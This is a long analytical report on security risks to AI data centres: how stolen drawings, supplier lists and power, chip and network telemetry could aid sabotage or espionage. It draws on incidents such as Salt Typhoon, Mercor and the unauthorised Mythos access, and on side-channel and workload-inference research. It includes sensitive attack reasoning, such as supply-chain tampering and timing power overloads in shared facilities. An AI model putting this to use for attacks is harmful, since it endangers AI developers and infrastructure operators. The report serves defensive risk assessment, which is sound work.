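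Dragos published its case study of the incident largely to promote its monitoring product, so its view of the danger deserves some caution. According to the case study, the utility changed its network architecture to remove any advantage the intruders had gained. The utility could not have changed the layout of its substations and power lines as easily.

In these cases, the agencies inferred the purpose from what the hackers collected and how they behaved. Only one public case indicates that a stolen design file helped with a later attack. It involves Salt Typhoon, another group that US officials link to China, best known for breaking into American telephone companies. Beijing has repeatedly denied being behind the group's intrusions, as iTnews' *US National Guard unit 'extensively' hacked by Salt Typhoon in 2024* notes.

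Salt Typhoon had extensive access to the network of one state's Army National Guard between March and December 2024. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025) reports that the hackers took network diagrams, administrators' passwords and other credentials, and a map of locations throughout the state. The traffic they collected also contained diagrams and credentials for the networks of Guard units elsewhere. These details come from a June 2025 Department of Homeland Security memo, which a transparency group obtained through a freedom of information request. SecurityWeek's *China’s Salt Typhoon Hacked US National Guard* reports that in 2023 and 2024 Salt Typhoon also stole 1,462 network configuration files belonging to about 70 government bodies and infrastructure operators in 12 sectors. These files contain the settings of devices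 such as routers and firewalls, including which connections each device allows.

According to the memo, quoted by MeriTalk, at least one of the stolen files "later informed their compromise of a vulnerable device" at another government agency. This is the closest documented link between stolen design information and a later attack. However, the memo does not describe what the file revealed or how much time it saved, and the device was already vulnerable. The second break-in was also a computer intrusion rather than physical sabotage. The National Guard Bureau told SecurityWeek that the attack had not prevented the Guard from carrying out its missions.

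The Salt Typhoon case applies fairly directly to an AI company's cluster, whose network also has routers, firewalls and configuration files. The pipeline and utility cases apply less well, because most of a data centre's equipment is within one fence. A utility's equipment may be spread over a whole county, so an attacker can learn a great deal from a map of it.

### The evidence from data centres

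In February 2023, Bloomberg's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants' Logins for Data Centers* described the theft of email addresses and passwords for the customer-support websites of two of Asia's largest data-centre operators, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore. Resecurity, the security firm that found the data, said about 2,000 customers were affected. Bloomberg also reported that hackers had logged into accounts and that experts thought the passwords might help someone gain physical access.

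STT GDC (2023) rejected that suggestion the same day. It said outside companies hosted the websites, which had no connection to its buildings' systems or to customers' computers, and that it had found no sign of unauthorised access or data loss. The passwords no longer worked. The company had first heard of a list of stolen logins in September 2021 and received further warnings about its Indian and Thai websites in January 2023.

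Even by the company's account, the websites mattered somewhat to its operations, because customers used them to book deliveries and to request cables between their equipment and someone else's. A genuine-looking booking might give a stranger a reason to be at the gate, though guards would presumably still check who had arrived. Neither account shows that anyone used the logins this way. The logins were not design information, so the episode mainly shows that criminals see some value in access to data-centre operators.

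*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report on AI facilities themselves, makes much stronger claims. Harris and Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent 12 months on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, former government hackers, data-centre executives and researchers at AI companies. They also visited data centres with former special forces operators to assess security.

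The brothers claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article for TIME, draws on a version of their report from which they had removed the details of the attack. If the estimate is right, the criminal groups in RAND's scheme could easily afford it. But it is unclear whether the $20,000 includes the cost of finding out which component to hit, which is the work a stolen drawing would save. Without the details, outside engineers cannot check the cost or the length of the outage.

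According to Perrigo, national security officials and data-centre operators also told the brothers about an attempted attack on a specific component at an American technology company's AI data centre. Had it succeeded, the whole facility would have been offline for months. This may be the most relevant incident on record, because the attackers seem to have known which part mattered. But the public account is second-hand and gives no date, place or culprit. The attackers could have learned about the component from a stolen drawing, an employee or general engineering knowledge.

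Interviews and site visits can show that experts consider an attack feasible, but not how often attackers try one or how often they fail. Most of the sources are anonymous, and people who specialise in breaking into buildings may rate the danger higher than the people who run those buildings. The report's redactions do suggest that the brothers thought the component's identity was worth hiding.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a third facility, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone that came down nearby. AWS told customers, in a statement quoted by AP, that the strikes had damaged buildings and interrupted their power, and that fire-fighting had caused water damage in some cases. The company expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers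 in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and it threatened other data centres in the region.

The strikes took two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region offline. Availability zones are groups of data centres that a cloud company keeps apart so that one fault should not affect two of them. This works well against independent accidents. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, two particular zones would fail together once in 10,000 days on average. The separation gave much less protection against two drones on the same morning, because those strikes were not independent.

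No public account suggests that Iran used secret design information. The locations of large data centres are hard to hide, and a drone can damage a building's structure and cut its power without being aimed at a particular room. Iran could easily have hit two zones by chance, without knowing which buildings belonged to which. If a region's sites were spread evenly across three zones and an attacker chose two at random, the two would be in different zones at least two-thirds of the time. Nobody has published the drones' exact aim points, so Iran may have had better information than it needed. The sites were general cloud facilities, and the reports do not describe any of them as a site for training large AI models.

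### Could an attacker manage without the drawings?

The Gulf strikes and parts of the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon cases support the view that a capable attacker can do without stolen drawings. Salt Typhoon got into networks through known flaws in Cisco and Palo Alto Networks equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Volt Typhoon studied its targets using ordinary web searches and public tools that list devices connected to the internet. It also tested whether OT equipment still accepted the manufacturer's default password. An operator that has not fixed such problems gains little from guarding its floor plans, because the attacker has an easier way in.

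Volt Typhoon's behaviour also suggests that drawings may not be essential to an attack, since one might otherwise expect the hackers to have taken them every time. Once inside a network, the group usually stole passwords, looked around and then stayed quiet. CISA and private security companies agree that it generally did not copy out other data, though the stolen SCADA and switchgear diagrams were an exception.

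But an intruder who can open a drawing on the victim's own server does not need to copy it. CISA describes the group as doing extensive research before a break-in and continuing to study the victim's systems for years afterwards, which suggests that the knowledge is useful to it. The hackers did not, however, need to steal documents separately beforehand. Learning from inside the network also risks detection, since each month there gives the defenders another chance to notice. Littleton found its intruders after about nine months. Drawings stolen from an architect could shorten the time an intruder needs inside the network, and the utility would have no way of detecting the theft on the architect's computer.

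General engineering knowledge is another substitute for a stolen drawing. Data centres use many standard products in familiar arrangements, and an experienced engineer could probably guess which rooms matter by looking at the outside of the building and a manufacturer's brochure. In the earlier example, suppose that such an engineer could narrow the 40 units to eight. A random choice among the 28 possible pairs would then have a 1 in 28 chance of being correct, rather than 1 in 780. Someone with the drawing would still be 28 times as likely as the engineer to choose correctly.

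An attacker with enough force also needs less design information. A country with enough drones can hit a whole building, or several, without needing to know which unit is which, but it will reveal itself and risk retaliation. A government that wants to delay a rival's training run without starting a war has to cause less visible damage, and a criminal group may have only one chance. Both would benefit more from design information than Iran did.

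The existing cases do not show how much design knowledge helps an attacker. None of the pipeline or utility intrusions described here ended in physical damage, so there is no informed attack to compare with an uninformed one. The hackers' interest in the SCADA decoys shows that they valued such documents, but intelligence agencies collect a great deal that they never use. The argument that design knowledge adds little is convincing for an open military strike and for the first break-in to a badly maintained network. It is much weaker for covert sabotage of a well-monitored site, where the attacker has too few attempts to learn by trial and error.

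## What can a thief do with information about suppliers?

Stealing a facility's drawings from an architect may be easier than stealing them from the AI company, but a thief first has to know which architect the company hired. The architect's name is information about a supplier, as are contract prices, delivery dates and the names of the engineers who service the equipment. This is different from information that a supplier holds, such as the drawings, network settings, passwords and consultants' reports on a customer's systems.

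Breaches of data held by suppliers often become public, because the hackers boast about them or the firm has to warn people whose personal details it has lost. Nobody has to announce the loss of a price list, so public cases probably understate the misuse of information about suppliers. The cases below are only partial examples of such misuse.

### Four uses of a supplier list

A thief can search the supplier list for the firm with the weakest security that has access to the target. A leading AI company may have a large security team, while the firm that services its chillers may have none and still connect remotely to the site's controls. Contracts that describe each firm's duties would show a thief which ones have this access.

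Hackers seem to have singled out an AI supplier, Mercor, in 2026. The start-up recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to help train models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Thousands of companies were exposed to the same compromised software, but the hacking group Lapsus$ targeted Mercor deliberately, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Lapsus$ would not have needed a stolen list of suppliers to make that choice, because Mercor's work for leading AI companies was publicly known.

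A thief can also pose as a known contractor. The caller who questioned a pipeline operator's network engineers used a similar pretext, claiming to be conducting a survey. If he had known which firm maintained the operator's firewalls and when its next visit was due, he could have presented the same questions as routine maintenance. The account by CISA and the FBI does not show that he used stolen supplier records.

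Staff can stop most impostors by calling the contractor back on a number they already have, even if the impostor knows every detail of the contract. Stolen supplier information therefore helps an impostor mainly when staff skip this check, or when the thief has also broken into the contractor's phone or email system.

Delivery schedules would be most useful to someone who wanted to tamper with equipment before it arrived. The think tank IAPS lists such tampering among the neglected threats to AI sites in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with and input from 21 security experts. An attacker could alter cables, cooling or power systems before installation to create a hidden way in. IAPS considers Chinese-made parts especially risky, but warns that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. It adds that responsibility for defence is spread across many vendors.

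Suppose a factory ships 5,000 power supplies a month, 50 of them to one data centre. An attacker who altered 50 at random would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one into that data centre. The rest would go to unrelated customers, any of whom might find the alteration and report it. An attacker who knew the order number could alter only the 50 meant for the data centre. Buyers can make this harder by ordering through an intermediary or by choosing units at random from a larger stock.

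IAPS cites no case of such tampering in its executive summary. A victim might not recognise the tampering, because a sabotaged pump that fails a year early can look like a faulty pump. IAPS also says hardware attacks are among those that need a state's advanced capabilities, so they are probably much rarer than break-ins at suppliers.

One customer of a cloud company can also tamper with a machine that another customer rents later. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes network cards that contain their own small computer. If a customer alters the software on the card, the change remains after the server's software is reinstalled and is still there for the next customer. SemiAnalysis found at least one rented machine whose card a customer could reach in this way, but does not report that anyone had altered it. To use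 such a card against an AI company, an attacker would need to know which machines the company was about to rent.

Contracts can also give a thief an advantage in the market for scarce parts. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for a transformer, and a competing manufacturer would sell one for $8 million. If that manufacturer saw the contract, it could bid $9.9 million for the next order and keep most of the difference. A rival AI company could use the contract's delivery dates to book the factory's next free slot first.

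A government might use stolen supplier information to find parts that its rival can buy from only one country. IAPS describes the dependence of AI data centres on some Chinese-made components as a chokepoint that adversaries could exploit. China's government would have less need than others to steal supplier contracts, because it could ask its own manufacturers what they ship. But stolen records could still reveal how many spares the buyer has and whether it has approved a substitute. Neither of the thefts from AI companies described earlier is known to have been used this way.

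### Johnson Controls and Red Hat

In September 2023 a ransomware gang attacked Johnson Controls, a major manufacturer of alarm and building automation systems. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files until the victim pays, and many also copy the files so that they can threaten to publish them. Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) feared that the gang had obtained floor plans of the department's buildings, according to *DHS investigating whether floor plans and other security information were exposed* (Alvarez and Lyngaas, 2023). According to an internal memo, the firm's contracts "depict the physical security of many DHS facilities".

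Dark Reading reports that the memo told staff to assume until further notice that the contractor stored DHS floor plans. Apparently the department could not immediately tell what the contractor held. The Record relayed another outlet's report that a gang called Dark Angels had claimed responsibility for the attack and demanded $51 million. The hackers also claimed to have taken 27 terabytes of data. Halcyon, a security vendor, reports in *Johnson Controls Confirms Sensitive Data Exfiltrated in Ransomware Attack* (2024) that by January 2024 the attack had cost the contractor $27 million and the contractor had confirmed that data was stolen.

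None of these accounts shows that the gang took floor plans or that anyone used them. The 27 terabytes is enough for 540,000 sets of drawings of the size in the earlier example, but it may include none. The case is still relevant to data centres, which buy the same kind of building controls. A customer in DHS's position has to plan as if its floor plans were stolen, because it cannot rearrange its buildings while the supplier investigates.

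In October 2025 Red Hat, an American software company, confirmed that someone had broken into a GitLab server that its consultants used to store code and project documents. The hackers took about 570 gigabytes of compressed data from more than 28,000 project folders, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA warned its members that the data included about 800 reports on customers. These contained details of the customers' infrastructure, configuration data and authentication tokens, which let software log in without a person typing a password.

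Red Hat's *Security update* described the loss in more general terms, saying that the server held collaboration on "select engagements". According to CyberScoop, the files included project specifications, code snippets and internal messages, and the company had found no sensitive personal data in them. That finding would not do much to reassure a customer worried about its network, since a network diagram contains hardly any personal data. Help Net Security's *Hackers claim to have plundered Red Hat’s GitLab repos* (2025) reports that the hackers' samples, which included reports on many large companies, were apparently genuine.

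FINRA warned that criminals could use the information to break into customers' networks, but this harm is unproven. Customers could cancel the tokens quickly, but the descriptions of their networks may have stayed useful for longer. A consultant's report also saves a thief some work, because an expert has already gathered the relevant details in one place.

### Mercor and the route to Mythos

Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their applications to AI services. Hackers compromised the library, and Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to the notice Mercor later sent to people affected, the intruder downloaded data, including personal information, from its systems in late March 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the intruder allegedly took about four terabytes.

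The stolen data included contractors' biometric details and screenshots of their computers, and Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-generated summary. If a contractor was working on an AI company's unreleased model at the time, the screenshots may show part of the project. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' data sets and details of their secret AI projects.

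Mercor later said that the effect on customers' and contractors' data was "very limited". Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. OpenAI and Anthropic may have stayed because they accepted Mercor's findings, or because they could not easily replace the company.

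The most serious claim about the Mercor breach is that it helped unauthorised users reach Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access so that they could repair their software before a wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing an unnamed person and documentation, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. A longer extract under the same title on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, describes the person as a worker at an Anthropic contractor who already had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work. The group guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The person said the Mercor breach had revealed such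 details.

The evidence for each step of this story differs in strength.

| Step | Who supports it | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor was a victim of the LiteLLM attack | Mercor | Strong |
| Mercor's stolen data revealed the format of Anthropic's model locations | The unnamed person | Weak |
| The group used that format to find Mythos | The unnamed person | Weak |
| The group entered through a contractor's access | The unnamed person; Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment | Moderate |

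Tom's Hardware presents the Mercor breach as the cause of the Mythos access, but a single anonymous participant's account is not enough to establish that. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the connection. Anthropic told AFP that it was investigating, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had revoked the access.

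Even if the person's account is accurate, the group might have managed without Mercor's data. A contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models had probably seen the format already. The group also ran bots that searched GitHub and other sites for details that AI companies had left unsecured. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic had itself exposed information about Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the launch. The leaked format may have saved some time, but the group probably could not have used a correct guess without the contractor's permission, unless the vendor's environment had no access controls.

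The known harm was small. According to the extract on Slashdot, the group avoided cybersecurity tasks and asked Mythos to build simple websites, hoping that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The episode is still a plausible example of the aggregation risk that NCSC describes. Few companies would treat a naming format as secret, and it was useful here only to someone who already had a means of access.

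### What customers of a shared cloud can see

Information can leak from a supplier without a break-in when several customers share its equipment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent chips from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 of these companies. The researchers found information about other customers, including banks, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies.

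At one company, anyone with the login details for a monitoring dashboard could retrieve every customer's measurements and logs. On another company's network, a standard diagnostic tool listed 532 machines and other connection points, with names that identified some customers. A thief who rented a few machines could see the same names and learn which AI labs relied on that supplier, without stealing anyone's supplier list.

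In one cluster, a series of weaknesses let the testers run commands on another customer's machines, though they demonstrated this only between two accounts they controlled. According to Nanos and colleagues, the companies either confirmed they had fixed the problems or let the testers verify the repairs within the 90 days allowed.

SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry and rates these cloud companies, and the article advertises its next set of ratings. The article concentrates on the most alarming findings, so it does not show how common serious flaws are. It may also understate the flaws, because the companies supplied the clusters for testing and had reason to prepare them well. The biggest AI developers usually take more precautions than ordinary customers. They rent whole machines instead of sharing them, and generally give the cloud company's staff only read access to their systems.

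### Keeping a list of suppliers

Defenders need a supplier list for much the same reason that thieves want one. When hackers compromised LiteLLM, every AI company had to find out which of its suppliers used the library. DHS similarly needed to know what Johnson Controls held. The supplier inventory in the SL5 draft would serve this purpose, and IAPS wants governments to map AI data centres' dependence on Chinese-made components. A map of the whole industry would be more valuable to an attacker than one company's list, because it would show which parts several developers use.

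An organisation can keep an inventory of its suppliers without letting all staff read it. Most staff need only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether any supplier with access to a particular building uses LiteLLM. A small team could keep the list behind an interface that answers such questions and logs who asked them, much as a company does with its model weights. This would protect the list less well than the weights, because supplier names are short. An employee who learned 20 names a day could reconstruct a list of 500 suppliers in 25 working days. But the employee's questions would be in the logs, whereas someone who photographed a printed list might leave no trace.

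This arrangement protects the complete list but not the individual facts. Each supplier knows its own prices and delivery dates and may mention a famous customer in its advertising unless the contract forbids it.

### How many suppliers to have

A second supplier protects a developer if a fire, bankruptcy or export ban stops the first from delivering, but it also needs its own copy of the drawings. Nanos and colleagues warn that every new vendor is a risk and brings subcontractors the customer has to check. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about Mythos, thought that each company Anthropic added to its early-access group made a leak more likely.

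The benefit of extra suppliers shrinks much faster than the risk of a leak grows. Suppose that in a given year each supplier has a 5 percent chance of failing to deliver and a 5 percent chance of leaking the drawings. Any one supplier can fill the whole order, and all failures and leaks are independent.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that none delivers | Chance that at least one leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
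| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | about 0.01% | about 14% |
| 5 | about 1 in 3 million | about 23% |

On these invented figures, a second supplier is worth having if a failed delivery would cost more than a leak. A third is worth having only if a failed delivery would cost more than 19 times as much as a leak, because the second has already removed most of the delivery risk. The administrative cost of each added supplier would raise both thresholds.

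Suppliers are rarely independent, which further weakens the case for diversity. Two chiller manufacturers may buy the same controller from the same factory, so an export ban could stop them both. The developer would then have given its drawings to two firms without making its supply much safer. The LiteLLM attack similarly exposed thousands of companies at once. To find these shared weaknesses, a developer has to know its suppliers' suppliers, which makes its inventory longer and more useful to a thief.

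Compartmentalisation can reduce what each leak reveals. If two contractors each receive drawings for half the site, a breach at one exposes only that half. But neither contractor can then quickly take over the other's work, which was the reason for hiring two. The developer could share the other half's drawings with a contractor only in an emergency, and accept a delay while that contractor learns the rest of the site.

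## What does telemetry reveal to someone who steals it?

A firm that has a site's drawings knows its layout, and if it also receives readings from the equipment, it knows what the site is doing for as long as the contract lasts. An AI company produces four kinds of such records. Facility telemetry covers power and cooling, cluster telemetry covers the chips and the network that joins them, usage telemetry covers customers and their requests, and security logs record who opened which file or door.

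Researchers have tested how much an outsider can infer from power, chip and network readings. Many of them wanted to help inspectors enforce a future agreement on AI development, but a thief with the same readings could use their methods. Evidence about usage telemetry and security logs comes mainly from leaks.

### Power and cooling

An electricity supplier has to meter a data centre to bill it, and the firms that maintain chillers, generators and building controls may read their equipment remotely. Cooling readings are a rough substitute for power readings because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. But cooling water warms too slowly to show second-by-second changes in power use.

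A thief can use a power reading to estimate how many chips a site has and how large a model it could train. Suppose the site draws 100 megawatts, and each accelerator (a GPU or similar AI chip) accounts for 1.4 kilowatts. The site then has about 71,000 accelerators. Suppose also that each one can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that during training. A run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would use

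71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That would have been large enough to interest the US government, which from October 2023 until January 2025 had an executive order requiring developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

The 1.4 kilowatts follows from Epoch AI's figures for a standard Nvidia rack. Cooling would add roughly a tenth at an efficient site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead assumes a peak of 850 watts for one accelerator board plus 250 watts of overhead. At 1.1 kilowatts each, the same 100 megawatts would supply about 91,000 accelerators. The speed and the 40 percent are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the speed depends heavily on the chip generation.

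These uncertainties multiply together. The table introduces them one at a time, using invented but plausible ranges, and gives the lowest and highest estimates for the same 90-day run.

| Uncertainty added | Range | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Power per accelerator | 1.1 to 1.7 kW | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of top speed achieved | 30% to 50% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
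| Share of the site working on the run | 60% to 100% | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Top speed of each accelerator | 1 to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ a second | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |

By the last row, the highest estimate is nearly 11 times the lowest, and the thief cannot tell whether the run passed the old reporting threshold. The errors would rarely all be in the same direction, so a typical estimate would be closer to the true value than these extremes. A delivery record that named the chip would remove the uncertainty about which chip was used and cut the ratio to about four.

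Anyone can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images. Stolen telemetry adds the actual load over time, which may show when a company filled a new hall, when a long training run began and how often it stopped.

Power readings can indicate whether a facility's chips are training a model or answering customers, although the total load does not show this directly. During training, the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues developed a program that tracks this cycle in a facility's power readings, even when it slowly speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and it raised a false alarm in 1 percent of cases without a run.

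Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of those power readings. They had no measurements from a real site with many GPUs, and they chose how much answering customers would make the power use fluctuate. Their program also mistakes other loads with a similar cycle for training. It needs at least two readings a second. A log of one-minute averages would be useless for detecting training because each value would blend about 60 cycles.

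Load changes can also be detectable from outside a facility. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) reports an experiment in which changes in a supercomputer's load appeared in the grid voltage about a kilometre away.

### Chips and networks

A company that rents out AI chips can usually read the chips' built-in sensors. Chip makers' support staff and outside monitoring services may receive the readings too. Careless storage can give even more people access, as at a cloud company where Nanos and colleagues found every customer's measurements on one dashboard.

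In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether such readings could identify the model a chip was training. They ran 26 variants of well-known neural networks on an MIT supercomputer and labelled 3,430 jobs. For each GPU, they took about a minute of seven readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They then trained several programs on four-fifths of the recordings and tested them on the rest.

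The best random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, identified the correct variant 93 percent of the time from the middle minute of each job. It used 28 numbers that described how much each reading varied and how the readings rose and fell together, rather than the full recordings. For the first minute, random forests reached only 83 percent, perhaps because loading data looks much the same whatever the model.

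A thief would find the task harder at a leading AI company. The program could identify only networks for which it had labelled examples, and nobody outside the company has labelled examples of a secret design. The networks were also small by today's standards. A rival with stolen readings might be able to tell that the company had changed its design, but not what the new design was.

It is easier to tell whether a chip is training a model at all. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads, which they had disguised in ways that were not in the classifier's training data.

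The lower figures matter more to an inspector, who has to allow for an operator that disguises its work. A thief can normally rely on the higher figure, because the company uses the same readings to run its cluster and has little reason to falsify them unless it expects someone to steal them. A competitor could also sort the machines into those that train models and those that serve customers, and so learn how the company divides its computing power. Sorting them would also remove the third uncertainty from the power estimate.

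In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU instead of using the built-in sensors. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished between training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The moment when training updates the weights was especially easy to recognise.

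The probe measured a side channel, a physical effect of computing that unintentionally reveals information. A thief would need access to the server to attach a probe, so this is a different operation from stealing a log. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other experiments in which researchers used side channels to recover a model's architecture and even its weights. IAPS believes today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and says secret chip designs make the problem hard for independent researchers to study. Governments shield some of their equipment under the TEMPEST standards.

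Network records reveal more about a company's methods. A large training run divides the work among thousands of GPUs, and a good way to divide it is an algorithmic insight. Companies that rent GPUs often don't tell the host how they divide the work. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed that the host can work this out from flow records, which list the start time, sender, receiver, size and duration of each transfer, but not its contents.

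The program first works out which GPUs belong to the same job by grouping those that exchange data, because GPUs working on different jobs don't need to communicate. It then compares the sizes of the transfers. If each machine holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next machine, the transfers between them are all the same size. If several groups of machines each hold a copy of the model, the copies exchange large updates at the end of every training step, in transfers of varying size. The program can use the timing of these updates to reconstruct when each step began and ended.

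The program correctly identified every training job and its arrangement from one minute of flow records. Its reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent. Some of the researchers work for Huawei Cloud and all the tests took place on their own platform, so the program might do less well on an unfamiliar cluster.

It also needs a map showing which GPUs are in the same machine, because transfers inside a machine never reach the network switches. The host has this map, but a thief would have to steal it separately or infer part of it from the names in the records. Someone with both the records and the map could count the steps in a run, notice when it failed and see how the company divided the work. The records would not reveal the training data or the exact calculation.

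Some of these methods may become less accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. A thief could still see how much computing was happening and which machines worked together.

### Timing an overload

Some data centres house several companies' computers on one power supply. The operator may promise these tenants more power in total than the supply can carry, since they seldom all need their full share at once. A hostile tenant who knew when its neighbours were busiest could add its own load then to try to cause an outage.

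Two experiments suggest that a tenant could find such moments without stealing any records. In *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2018) estimated neighbours' power demand from small voltage disturbances in the shared power lines. In their prototype, the estimates had a correlation above 0.90 with actual demand (1 would be a perfect match), and an attacker could have exploited 64 percent of the opportunities for an overload. In *A First Look at Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, Islam, Ren and Wierman used heat from the neighbours' computers, and an attacker could have exploited 53 percent of the opportunities.

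Stolen power records could serve the same purpose if the neighbours' demand followed a regular pattern. Live readings would be more useful, because an attacker needs to know the current load. The danger is greater for companies that rent part of a shared site, since an AI developer that fills a whole building has no neighbours who could overload its supply in this way.

### Customers and their requests

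More organisations handle usage telemetry than handle readings from the building. An AI company may send usage telemetry to analytics firms and support contractors, and customers who buy through a reseller give that reseller a record of their requests. A competitor that knew the volume of each customer's requests could estimate revenue and decide which customers to approach. The requests themselves can contain passwords, source code and business plans.

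OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how developers used the website for its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel after sending a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). They exported data about some of OpenAI's customers. Mixpanel discovered the breach on 9 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI received a copy of the stolen data only on 25 November, so for 16 days it could not check exactly what the hackers had. In December it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

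DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left much more sensitive data open to the internet that January. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, discovered a database of more than a million log entries that anyone could read without a password. They found it "within minutes" of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz contacted the company.

| Information | DeepSeek's database | OpenAI's data at Mixpanel |
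| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with the model | Yes | No |
| Secret keys that give software access | Yes | No |
| Details of internal systems | Yes, including directory structures and service names | No |
| Customers' names and email addresses | Not on Wiz's list | Yes |
| Customers' rough location, browser and operating system | Not on Wiz's list | Yes |
| Record of requests | Yes, at least in part | No |
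| Known theft | None reported | Yes |

Neither company's exposed data is known to have included model weights, power readings or chip measurements. The Mixpanel data was mostly useful as a partial list of OpenAI's customers. Work email addresses usually show a person's employer, so a thief could see which companies were building with OpenAI's models and send their developers convincing fraudulent messages. OpenAI warned its customers about such messages and stopped using Mixpanel.

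DeepSeek's logs would have helped a thief more, because a working key can give immediate access to a system. But they would have been a poor guide to demand, because the database probably covered only some of the traffic. The earliest entries dated from 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz announced its discovery. A million entries in that time is fewer than 50,000 a day, which seems low for a chatbot that was attracting worldwide attention.

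Middlemen can leak similar information about several AI companies at once. 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, exposed more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. The logs contained prompts, replies, the model used, the time and the cost. A competitor could have used these details to see which models the service's customers preferred for particular tasks and what they paid. Cybernews' researchers discovered the leak in early August 2026 and saw that it was closed a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Cybernews had no evidence that anyone else had copied the files.

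Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes how researchers at Dragos tested how far prompts travel. Over five months, they sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses. No legitimate system would use these, so any attempt to use one meant that someone had seen the prompt. The researchers concluded that at least three providers had exposed data to intruders. Thieves took a couple of hundred fake keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.

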